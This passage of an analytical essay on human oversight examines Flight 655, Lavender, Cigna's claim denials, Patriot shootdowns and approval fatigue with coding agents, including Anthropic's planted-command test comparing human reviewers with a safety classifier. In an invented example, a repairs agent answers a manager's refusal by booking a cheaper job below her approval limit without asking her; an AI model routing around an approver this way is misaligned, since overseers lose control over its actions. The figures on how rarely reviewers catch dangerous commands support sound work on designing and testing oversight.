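Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he used. He thought stress had led a petty officer to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack the officer expected, which Fogarty called "scenario fulfillment". He also thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis data alone. Time reported leaked findings under the title *Blaming Men Not Machines*.

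It is a good explanation of part of what happened. The officer advising Rogers had the correct altitude on the console in front of him, and Crist pointed out that a quick look would have shown the aircraft climbing. Instead, the officer passed on the petty officer's reports, which ended in shouting. The case is therefore a bad example of people trusting a machine too much, because the machine had the right altitude and the approver never received it.

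However, operator error explains less of the decision to fire. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that even without the F-14 report, the aircraft would have kept its hostile label and the crew would probably have acted no differently. He also doubted that the altitude report was decisive, whereas Crist thought it might have been pivotal. If Crowe was right, a crew that made neither mistake could still have shot down the airliner because of its label, its course and the shortage of time. Crowe was defending the captain and had reason to play down the errors, but his argument implies that the arrangement around the captain was at fault.

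One possible cause does not fit neatly under either heading. Aegis first gave the airliner the track number 4474, then switched to 4131, the number the American frigate USS Sides was using for it. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, Rogers asked about 4474 and was told that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of a US Navy jet that had since been given that number. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. But his own timeline records 4474 reappearing on a friendly aircraft about 110 miles away, and an operator on the Vincennes selecting that track for five seconds, when its speed was 448 knots. Rogers may therefore have asked a sensible question and been misled by a true answer about the wrong aircraft. The timeline does not prove this, but it makes the possibility hard to dismiss.

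The captain of the Sides judged the same aircraft to be an airliner. The Naval History and Heritage Command adds that he kept this to himself because he assumed that the Vincennes, with Aegis, had a better picture than he did. We can't tell from comparing the two captains whether a better captain on the Vincennes would have saved the flight, because they faced different situations. The Sides was some 18 miles away and the aircraft was on course to pass it, while the Vincennes was in the middle of a gunfight with the aircraft coming straight at it.

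The two explanations also call for different repairs. The Navy should retrain or discipline a few sailors if the cause was operator error, but change the labelling rule and the displays if it was the configuration, since the next crew would inherit both. The commanders largely acted as if the configuration was the cause, although Fogarty had blamed nobody and praised the system. Crist undertook to correct the rule about aircraft from Iran, and Crowe recommended that the designers look at ways to show on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Bode and Watts report that a seven-year research project then led to changes in the Aegis interface.

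### Agency distributed between people and machines

Bode and Nadibaidze (2024) offer a general account of such cases in *Human-machine Interaction in the Military Domain and the Responsible AI Framework*. They define agency as the ability to make choices and act, and argue that it is distributed when people work with AI, because each decision combines human and machine contributions that are hard to tell apart. The machine's apparent contribution also goes back to people who have become "invisible" by the time anyone uses the system, including programmers, the workers who label training data and the people whose data it is. On this account, whoever reduced a 20-mile airway to a line on a screen had a part in the decision to fire.

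A later policy brief, *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025), recommends that armed forces place their practices on a spectrum from human to machine agency and watch which way they move. This could reveal a gradual loss of human influence, but a position on the spectrum leaves out too much. The Vincennes would sit near the human end, since people made every identification and a person turned the key, yet Rogers had poor control over the outcome. Answering the seven questions takes longer but would have revealed the labelling rule and the missing altitude display.

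Bode also suggests that leaving more to the machine may be less of a problem in data processing than in nominating targets. That sounds reasonable, but the two tasks are hard to separate, because a summary of the evidence can determine what the next person or program proposes.

### The same questions for an AI agent

An AI agent also involves many people its user never meets. The model developer influences how the agent reads a vague instruction and how confidently it describes its plans. The product company writes the harness, the default permission rules and the wording of the approval prompts. The employer sets the goal, connects the accounts and decides how much work one person must supervise. The connected accounts limit what the agent can find out and how much damage one approval can do. Other agents may prepare its input or act on its output. The user gives the instruction and answers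 the approval prompts, and is usually the only one of these people present when the agent acts.

In a hypothetical case, a letting company uses an agent to arrange repairs in its flats. A second agent, from another vendor, summarises each tenant's message in one line. The repairs agent then chooses a contractor, and a property manager called Priya must approve any job over £500.

A tenant writes that a bedroom wall is wet again three weeks after the company had it repainted, and attaches a photo of a stain spreading from the bathroom side. The other agent summarises this as "mould, bedroom wall, low urgency". The repairs agent looks for the cheapest firm that treats mould, then asks Priya to approve mould treatment and repainting in flat 14 for £620. She approves it because the price is normal for that job. The wall needed a plumber, but the summary left out the signs of a leak, so that option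 was gone before the repairs agent started.

| Question | Answer in the invented case | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Close requests within two days at the lowest cost | The company's directors |
| Building and tuning | A general-purpose model, with summaries from another vendor's agent | The model developer and the two vendors |
| Thresholds and defaults | A prompt only for jobs over £500 | The company's administrator |
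| Tempo | The two-day target and the number of flats per manager | The company's directors |
| What the approver sees | The job, the flat and the price | The product company |
| After a yes | The agent books the job and pays a deposit | The product company and the administrator |
| After a no | The agent looks for a cheaper job | The product company |

Priya does not appear in the last column. Even her power to refuse is weaker than it looks, because refusing this proposal removes her from the decision. If she says no, the agent finds a firm that will repaint the wall for £480 and books it without asking her, since the price is now below the limit.

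The limit is also based on price, which is a fair guide to the risk of overspending but a poor guide to the risk of leaving a tenant with a leak. Suppose the company receives 120 requests in a week. The agent answers 30 of them with advice, such as opening a window, books 78 jobs for £500 or less, and sends 12 to Priya. Advice costs nothing, so if the agent mistakes a leak for condensation, Priya will never get a prompt, however much damage the leak does.

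A quick way to use such a map is to find where the right answer was lost. In flat 14, the possibility of a leak never reached Priya, so telling her to be more careful would achieve little. The company could show her the original message and photo, or make the agent ask about any repair that has failed before. On the Vincennes, the right answer did reach the approver. An officer stood up and told Rogers that the aircraft was possibly commercial, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge it. But the hostile label and a stream of reports about an F-14 outweighed that possibility. The remedy there would have been to give the doubt more weight, for instance by requiring someone to check the altitude before firing.

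### Whether everyone escapes responsibility

A map like this could become an excuse, because if the developer, the vendors, the directors and Priya all contributed to the ruined wall, each can blame the others. The aftermath of Flight 655 gives this worry some support. Fogarty described a long list of contributing factors and found no negligent or culpable conduct by anyone in the US Navy. Crowe placed the principal responsibility on Iran. The Secretary of Defense then had an administrative censure withdrawn, according to his memorandum in another copy of the US Department of Defense file.

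But explaining an outcome by several causes does not divide the responsibility for it. Whoever wrote the rule that treated every aircraft from Iran as an assumed enemy is fully answerable for that rule, whatever the petty officer did with his read-out. An account that stops at operator error lets more people escape responsibility, because it leaves out the person who wrote the rule. The objection is stronger against an account that attributes the outcome to "the system" and names nobody.

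Some versions of the theory do encourage this vagueness. Bode's policy brief draws on the idea that agency lies in the relations between people and machines rather than in either one. That may be good sociology, but only people can be questioned or dismissed. Bode recognises this difficulty. She notes that the law needs human addressees, and she insists that recognising distributed agency does not mean giving up the demand for people who can exercise judgement. Bode and Nadibaidze's idea that the machine's apparent choices can be traced back to people is more useful to an assessor.

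Before it switches the agent on, the letting company could put a name beside each answer in the table, so that one director signs for the two-day target and the administrator signs for the £500 limit. The product company would have to say in its contract who decided that the agent may try again after a refusal. Sometimes everyone who signed will have made a defensible choice and the combination will still do harm. Nobody may deserve punishment for that, but the letting company would at least know who has to change what before the next tenant reports a wet wall.

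## Measuring whether approvers have the time and attention to catch errors

Of the seven questions about a configuration, the one about tempo is the easiest to answer with a number. A single decision took 20 seconds for bombing targets, according to one anonymous officer, and 1.2 seconds for insurance claims, according to company records. Neither figure measures the catch rate, which requires a separate test.

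### Twenty seconds for a target in Gaza

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) reports that the Israeli army used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Six anonymous intelligence officers told Abraham that the system marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war, and that officers did not have to check why it had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. The figure of 20 seconds per target comes from only one of the six, who normally spent about that long making sure the target was male before authorising a bombing.

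The officers also knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. According to Ynet, an Israeli news site, this figure came from an intelligence unit that checked a random sample of the system's results and found 90% of them accurate, after which the army approved its extensive use. The 10% is therefore the system's error rate before any officer reviewed its output. If it held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong there even by the army's own criteria. The share of those mistakes that officers caught is unknown.

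The officers probably caught only a small share of the errors if they all worked as this one did. Checking a target's sex reveals a mistake only when the system has marked a woman. A man with no connection to either group would pass even if the officer spent 20 minutes on the check, so more time would not have helped the officer find most of the likely errors this way.

Israel's army, the IDF, disputes the whole account. It told The Guardian that it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives, that the system in question is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The last point does not contradict the officer, who was describing what happened rather than what the directives required.

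More testimony has appeared since, though little of it is independent. The documentary *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) is based on interviews with 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. Some describe Lavender by name, according to an AFP report in Gulf Times. But Abraham also wrote the 2024 article, the witnesses are again anonymous, and the filmmakers had already published some of the testimony in earlier investigations, so the 24 may include some of the original six. The IDF categorically rejected the film's allegations and said that nobody could verify who the witnesses were. In October, the army again denied that it had let AI select targets (Ben Kimon, 2026, *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*). *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, makes the fair point that outsiders cannot fully judge such claims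 unless the army gives access to its systems.

Even on Abraham's account, a strike received more scrutiny than the 20-second check on the target. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* points out that one of his sources described a further examination of collateral damage after that check. This is a reasonable correction, but the later examination estimates how many other people a strike would harm, so even if done perfectly, it would not reveal that the target was the wrong man.

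The officers did not choose how many targets to review. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, a fiercely critical opinion article, recounts a cabinet discussion about 48 hours into the war in which the chief of staff reported 1,500 targets struck and the prime minister asked why it was not 5,000. By 10 November 2023 the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, or about 430 a day. At that volume, the army has to find many more reviewers or accept much shorter reviews.

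### 1.2 seconds for an insurance claim

The evidence on Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, is better because the numbers come from its own documents, which the investigative newsroom ProPublica examined with The Capitol Forum. Cigna's PXDX system compares each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that the company accepts for each diagnosis and flags the mismatches. A company doctor then signs the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. In two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, averaging 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said that "it takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

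PXDX is a lookup list that needs no machine learning, but the doctor who signs the denials is in much the same position as someone approving an AI system's output. Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer denies it on medical grounds. The signature formally meets this requirement, but Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, said openly that no doctor or nurse reviews these cases.

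ProPublica reported that Cigna refused to pay for a patient's $350 vitamin D blood test, which his doctor had ordered, because it was not medically necessary. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient had no earlier record of a deficiency, even though the test was meant to find out whether he had one. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX denial. At that rate, an organisation that judges its reviewers by complaints would not learn about most of their mistakes.

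Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it had built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to describe doctors as rejecting claims unexamined. It also said that nobody lost care because the reviews take place after treatment. It declined to give further details. Cigna is right that patients did not lose care, but they still receive the bill when a claim is rejected.

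In 2023 two Cigna members sued the company in federal court in California. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news publication, the members allege that Cigna breaks state rules requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim. Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable". Like ProPublica, the complaint gives an average of 1.2 seconds, but its description of the system closely follows ProPublica's wording, so it should not count as a second source for the number.

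### How many seconds an approver has

An assessor does not need leaked documents to find out whether reviewers have enough time. A simple division gives an upper limit:

seconds available per decision = (hours set aside for review × 3,600) ÷ number of decisions

One Cigna medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. If she worked 40 eight-hour days and did nothing else, she had 9.5 seconds per claim. Even a doctor determined to open every file could not have done so in that time. According to a later ProPublica article republished by PNHP, a doctors' organisation, Cigna's dashboards in early 2022 allowed four minutes for a prior authorisation, a request to approve expensive treatment in advance. Medical directors complained that this was too short to do a good job. At four minutes each, 121,000 claims would have kept about 25 doctors busy for the same two months.

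The calculation for an AI agent is less exact because approval prompts interrupt other work and nobody sets aside hours for them. The assessor can ask users how much of the day they will spend on prompts. Say a developer gets 60 prompts a day and is willing to spend 20 minutes on them, which leaves 20 seconds for each. The assessor then times a competent colleague as she properly examines a sample of the prompts. If she needs 45 seconds on average, the developer has time to examine about 26 of the 60 and will have to approve the rest without a proper check.

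This test can show only that a review is impossible, not that it is good. Logs of the time people spent can also mislead, because an average hides the variation. A user who approves 50 harmless commands in one second each and then spends five minutes on a dangerous one has done the job well, but averages less than seven seconds per command. Logged time can also include time spent on other things, since someone may leave a prompt open for ten minutes while making coffee. The time people spend on the riskiest proposals is more informative than the overall average.

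### Why the approval rate proves nothing

The share of proposals that people approve is also easy to get from the logs. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic infers that many of them click through reflexively. They may well do so, but the approval rate alone cannot establish it, because it also depends on how many of the proposals deserved a refusal.

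Three invented users each see 1,000 prompts and refuse 30 of them, so all three approve 97%:

| User | Dangerous proposals | Dangerous ones refused | Harmless ones refused | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 0 | 100% |
| B | 10 | 1 | 29 | 10% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 30 | Cannot be calculated |

User A is a perfect reviewer, and user B approves almost every dangerous action. We can't tell whether user C is careful, because the agent never proposed anything dangerous. If only one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of prompts, nearly the same rate as someone who approves everything without checking.

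Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual actions. It interprets this as a sign of closer scrutiny, which is plausible because plans are easier to understand than shell commands and users see fewer of them. But users also reject plans because they have changed their minds or prefer another approach, sometimes as part of drafting the plan together with Claude. To find out whether users are better at catching dangerous plans than dangerous actions, someone would have to put dangerous steps into plans and count how many users catch.

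The logs do not record which approvals were mistakes. An investigator can look for approved actions that later caused damage, but this misses the mistakes that nobody has noticed yet. The simplest solution is to plant errors among the proposals. The tester knows which proposals she made wrong, so the catch rate is the share of planted errors that approvers stopped.

### Anthropic's test with planted commands

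Anthropic published the usage data together with such a test. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and they were told it was a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in a test environment and approved or refused its actions as usual. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no damage.

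The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic ran the same commands past auto mode, in which an automated classifier decides whether an action may go ahead, and it blocked 937, or 89.0%. It also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and that the testers stopped 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

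| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a company used both a person and the classifier, and ran a command only when both approved it, it would stop 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.6%) and let 110 through. Adding the person raises the classifier's catch rate by about half a percentage point.

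In this test, people were worse at catching the commands that the classifier missed than the ones it caught. They stopped 14.6% of the commands that the classifier also blocked, but only 6 of the 116 (5.2%) that it allowed. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, so the commands that the classifier missed were apparently hard for people as well. Because the testers caught only six, the true rate could be anywhere between about 2% and 11%, but even 11% is low for a second line of defence.

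The test also provides a rare measurement of approval fatigue. About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who saw it after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people rather than the same person over time. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor randomized when the command appeared. If it did not, some of the drop may have another cause. For instance, people who click quickly get through more prompts and may have been careless from the start.

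The decline is still easy to believe. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and a user sees 50 a day, she will see a dangerous one about every four weeks. Reading each of the others carefully takes a few seconds and gains her nothing. But fatigue explains only part of the result, since even fresh testers missed 83% of the dangerous commands. Shorter sessions or more breaks might bring a tired reviewer back to catching 17%, which is still very poor.

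### How far the result can be trusted

Anthropic tested its own product and published the results in the article that announced auto mode as the new default, so it had an interest in finding a large gap between the classifier and people. A company in that position can choose commands that suit its classifier without falsifying anything, and Anthropic describes the commands it used only as "clearly dangerous".

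The test conditions probably raised the human catch rate in some ways and lowered it in others. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and someone whose company's database is at stake may read more carefully. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, and a real mistake is often less obvious than a command that someone picked for being dangerous. The request to delete duplicate files looks ordinary until one opens the files. It would be unwise to assume that the catch rate in a hospital or a bank would also be 13.6%. But with 1,053 people, chance accounts for only about two percentage points either way, and the test conditions would have to be very misleading for the true rate to be good.

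A more serious omission is the test's false-alarm rate, the share of harmless commands that each side refused. Without it, a high catch rate could come from a reviewer who refuses everything, which would be useless in practice. The article's only evidence on this comes from Gusto, an Anthropic customer, where about 10% of sessions included at least one refusal by the classifier. The article does not give the number of those refusals that were justified.

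Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded how harmful each session was and whether the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison has the advantage of using real work, but users chose their own mode. Some may have chosen manual approval because their work was risky, so the mode itself may not have caused the difference.

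Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about the security of AI agents, agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that constant requests for confirmation are clearly not going to produce safe behaviour. He also notes that the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He asks for more independent confirmation of the article's separate claim that auto mode resists attacks hidden in the material an agent reads.

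### What users do when the prompts become too many

Approval fatigue can lead to careless clicking, but many users remove the prompts altogether, and their refusals then disappear from the statistics too. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version in June 2026 had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking. Most of these rules are much broader than they look. About 43% of users had a broad rule, such as one that allows every Python program, and another 5% allowed every shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips the permission checks.

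An assessment should always include the number of actions that nobody reviewed. If a developer allows all Python programs to run without approval, she may go from 60 prompts a day to 15, which gives her four times as long for each. An assessor who looks only at those 15 prompts could easily conclude that oversight is improving, even though some dangerous actions no longer reach the developer.

### Evidence from outside the company

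Independent evidence on how people supervise agents is less direct. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from more than 700 public software projects. The developers had chosen to record their sessions, so they are probably keener and more attentive than most. The agents made 2 million tool calls in response to 229,000 user prompts, or roughly nine actions per prompt.

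These developers took an active part. Those using Claude Code interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, and after about 46% of their prompts they pushed back by correcting it, rejecting the result or reporting a failure. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, much less often than an earlier Anthropic study had reported. The Stanford team used a language model to label the pushback, so the 46% figure may not be exact.

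This 46% and the 3% of prompts that users refuse measure different things, so the higher figure does not show that people supervise well. Developers push back when the result is visibly wrong, for example when a button does not work. Less visible faults often seem to get past the same people. Baumann and colleagues scanned the code that developers accepted for known security flaws. They found 0.47 new flaws per 1,000 lines where the agent had written practically all of the code, compared with 0.15 where developer and agent wrote it together and 0.12 where the developer wrote it alone. Yet users pushed back about equally often in all three kinds of session. The projects may have differed in other ways, but frequent pushback does not guarantee that users catch dangerous mistakes.

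Frequent pushback is also most reassuring when people can undo the agent's mistake, such as a badly written function, because correcting the agent after it has deleted a database is too late.

### Estimating the harm that gets through

A catch rate becomes more useful when it is combined with the number of decisions and the share of them that are bad:

missed harm = N × p × (1 − c)

If N proposals reach the approver in some period, a share p of them are wrong or dangerous, and the approver catches a share c of those, then N × p × (1 − c) is the expected number of harmful actions that go ahead despite the review. Multiplying that number by the average cost of such an action gives an estimate of the harm in money.

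If a software company's developers answer 10,000 approval prompts a month and one in 1,000 is dangerous, then N is 10,000, p is 0.001, and the agents propose ten dangerous actions a month. The table applies the catch rates from Anthropic's test.

| Who checks | c | Dangerous actions that get through each month |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 10.0 |
| People after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 9.5 |
| People on average | 13.6% | 8.6 |
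| The classifier | 89.0% | 1.1 |
| The classifier and people | 89.6% | 1.0 |

When the developers' approvals are the only check, they prevent fewer than two of the ten dangerous actions. If the company already has the classifier, keeping the approvals prevents one additional dangerous action about every 17 or 18 months. At five seconds per prompt, the developers spend 14 hours a month on approvals, or roughly 240 hours for each additional dangerous action they stop. That could be worth the time if the action would have wiped out the customer database, but not if somebody would have lost only an afternoon.

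The least reliable number in the formula is usually p, the share of proposals that are dangerous. A company can estimate it by having an expert review a random sample of old proposals, but if only one in 1,000 is dangerous, a sample of 500 will often contain none. Comparing two ways of checking the same proposals doesn't require knowing p, because N and p are the same for both and cancel out. In Anthropic's test, people missed 910 commands and the classifier missed 116, so people alone would let through about eight times as many dangerous proposals as the classifier, whether such proposals are common or rare.

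The formula treats the catch rate, c, as fixed, which the evidence on fatigue contradicts. Doubling the number of prompts doubles the dangerous proposals and probably lowers the catch rate, so missed harm more than doubles. The formula also covers only the proposals that reach a person, so harm from actions that the permission rules allow without review has to be added separately.

### Running a planted-error test

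Few organisations can hire 1,053 testers, but a small version of the test is within reach of most. Airports have long done something similar by inserting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of luggage. For an approval gate it could work as follows:

1. Collect realistic mistakes, preferably from the organisation's own incidents, and include subtle ones.
2. Replace the text of a real prompt with one of these mistakes, and make sure that approving it has no effect.
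3. Choose the moments at random, so that some fall at the end of a long day.
4. Record how often people refuse harmless proposals as well.
5. Show the reviewers afterwards what they caught and missed.

The same method would work for the bank's recruiter from the section on the AI Act. The bank could add ten fictitious applications from well-qualified people, have the software rank them near the bottom, and count how many of those rankings she corrects. If she has 30 seconds for each application and corrects one of the ten, the bank learns much more about whether her oversight is effective than it would by checking that the override button works.

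A small test gives only a rough estimate of the share of errors reviewers catch. If they stop 16 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate of their catch rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. If they stop none, the true rate is very probably below 17%, which is precise enough to show that the approval step needs changing.

Planting errors more often would produce a result sooner but would also distort it. Reviewers who learn that one prompt in 20 is a test will read more carefully than they do in ordinary work, where perhaps one in 1,000 is dangerous. If each reviewer sees 50 prompts per workday, one planted error a week is one prompt in 250. At that rate, a single reviewer would need 20 weeks to see 20 planted errors. A team of ten would need only two weeks, but the team's combined result could hide a member who approves everything.

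## Checking whether approvers know enough to disagree

More time helps a reviewer only if she can use it to learn something new. If all the evidence she can see comes from the system that made the proposal, she could study it for hours and still have no reason to disagree. She can test each piece of evidence by asking whether it would look different if the system were wrong. In 2003, operators of American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft after relying on evidence that would have looked much the same whether the system was right or wrong.

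### What the Patriot crews could see

A Patriot battery's radar tracks objects in the air, and its software classifies each one as an aircraft or a type of missile and shows it to the operators as a symbol. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has more than 35 years' experience of such systems. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower and more cluttered airspace, where it is more likely to misidentify objects.

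Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery. The software recognised such missiles by their flight profile and other features. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many models available worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent.

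The crew checked before firing by sending an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The software already used a missing reply as one of the features by which it recognised a hostile missile, so the crew's check was not independent of the software. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display, which misled both the software and the crew checking it.

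Other evidence could have told them more:

| Evidence | Would it have looked different for a friendly aircraft with faulty IFF? | Did the crew have it? |
|---|---|---|
| The missile symbol | No | Yes |
| A reply to the encrypted IFF query | No | They asked and got none |
| A reply to the unencrypted IFF query | Perhaps, depending on the fault | No, the battery had not loaded the codes |
| The wider picture of air traffic | Yes | No, their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States |
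| The aircraft's next change of course | Yes | No, they fired first |

The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about one minute to decide, while Hawley, in a later paper, puts it at less than ten seconds. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the software would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. The crew would have been helped by that new evidence rather than by more time to think about what they already had.

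The second shootdown, on 2 April, killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war. Operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and the matching reports made them "increasingly confident". The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. But both batteries used the same kind of system, so the second report was weaker evidence than one from a different kind of sensor would have been.

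Hawley gives a different account, in which radar interference had created a false missile track. The interceptor, which has its own seeker, searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F/A-18. The officer at the command centre had not meant to fire. After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before each launch, so they put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. When the officer ordered the launchers to "ready" to prepare, the first available one fired.

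The two accounts conflict on what the radar detected and whether anyone intended a launch. In both, however, the people in charge lacked a fact they needed, either what the object was or what their own order would do.

### Why the crews trusted the system

American Patriot units engaged 11 targets during the invasion, nine of which were real missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged the missile defence a substantial success. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000. Someone who knew only that rate could reasonably have trusted the system.

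An operator looking at a missile symbol needs a different number, the share of such symbols that are wrong. Nobody has published it, but 2 of the 11 engagements (18%) hit friendly aircraft. The two figures differ so much because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate produces a noticeable share of wrong targets. The same arithmetic applies to any system that searches for something rare, such as fraud.

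The Army had taught the crews to trust the system anyway. Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that operational tests had already revealed misclassifications, but these were never covered in operator training or procedures. Users still believed that the software would not confuse aircraft with missiles. An Army board of inquiry criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army had also cut training and staffed the crews with less experienced people. According to Bode and Watts, the officer who decided to fire on the Tornado was a 22-year-old second lieutenant just out of training.

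Over-trust is part of the explanation, since a more sceptical crew might have waited. But scepticism alone would not have told them which symbols to doubt, and doubting all of them would have let real missiles through. Hawley traces the operators' failings to decisions that developers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. The British inquiry likewise found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed the rules of engagement, and it listed the classification criteria, the training and the missing codes among the contributory factors.

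### What the Army changed

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This moved the decision to people with a wider view of the airspace, but a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for a crew to ask permission. Hawley says the rule in effect took Patriot "out of the fight". Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the rule's drawback never became apparent.

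The Army added more oversight of engagement decisions and put similar incidents into its training. Instructors began teaching crews how to query the system to confirm or refute a classification. Hawley thinks the most important change was accepting that the system is not always right. But he found in 2017 that training had not become much longer, and that routine postings still moved operators on before they were proficient. Tests of upgraded software continued to produce the same kinds of incident, particularly when events departed from the script. Querying the system can also show only why the software chose a label, and cannot supply a fact that the software lacks.

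A similar failure occurred on 22 December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American fighters returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. One hit its target, and the crew ejected. According to The Washington Times (2025), new operators had just come on shift and did not know that the ship's system for identifying friendly aircraft (IFF) was malfunctioning. The crew that fired on the Tornado more than 21 years earlier also did not know that identification equipment was broken. The Durango Herald reports that Navy investigators largely blamed poor training and over-reliance on technology. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators also found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it.

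### Experiments on automation bias

Accident investigators cannot easily separate automation bias from missing information, because they never see the same crew decide without the machine. Experimenters can do so by giving people the same kind of task with correct advice, wrong advice and no advice. If people do worse with wrong advice than with none, the advice has led them away from better judgements they could have made themselves.

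Suppose reviewers get 70% of cases right alone, 85% when a system gives them correct advice and 40% when its advice is wrong. If the system is right 90% of the time, reviewers using it get 80.5% of cases right overall (0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 40). That improvement of more than ten percentage points gives the organisation good reason to keep the system. But reviewers are there to catch the system's errors, and in the cases where it is wrong, their accuracy falls from 70% to 40%.

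The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an experiment, published in *Radiology*, in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with classifications suggested by an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly, even among experienced radiologists. They could all see the mammograms, so independent evidence does not help much if people stop using it.

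Gaudeul and colleagues (2025), at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, ran a larger and more recent experiment on discrimination with 1,400 professionals making hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, some from a version that was not, and others received none. The EDPS reports that the professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and that they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

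This is a bad result for oversight, because a reviewer who is as likely to accept bad advice as good advice adds nothing, however often she refuses. A test that is too small can miss a real difference, but that is less of a worry with 1,400 people. Automation bias is not the only possible explanation. People who put the company first may recognise unfair advice and follow it anyway, and better information would not change their decisions.

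Anthropic's 2026 test, in which people stopped 13.6% of planted commands, measured something different. The dangerous text was on the screen, so the testers who missed it mostly lacked attention or expertise. An error that does not appear on the screen should be even harder to catch.

### The legal duty to enable awareness

The EU AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. This is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and Laux and Ruschemeier believe the provision is the first in EU law to name one. They argue that the deployer's general duty to assign competent and well-supported overseers should also cover the bias, as far as the deployer controls its causes. On this reading, the software company from the earlier example would have to account for the bias when designing its ranking screen, and the bank would have to do so when training its recruiter.

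Awareness is a weak requirement. If the bank halves the recruiter's caseload, she will probably rely on the software less, but this falls outside the literal wording because it doesn't make her more aware of anything. A warning on her screen falls within the wording even if she ignores it. Telling the Patriot crew that people tend to over-trust machines would not have told them that their IFF codes were missing.
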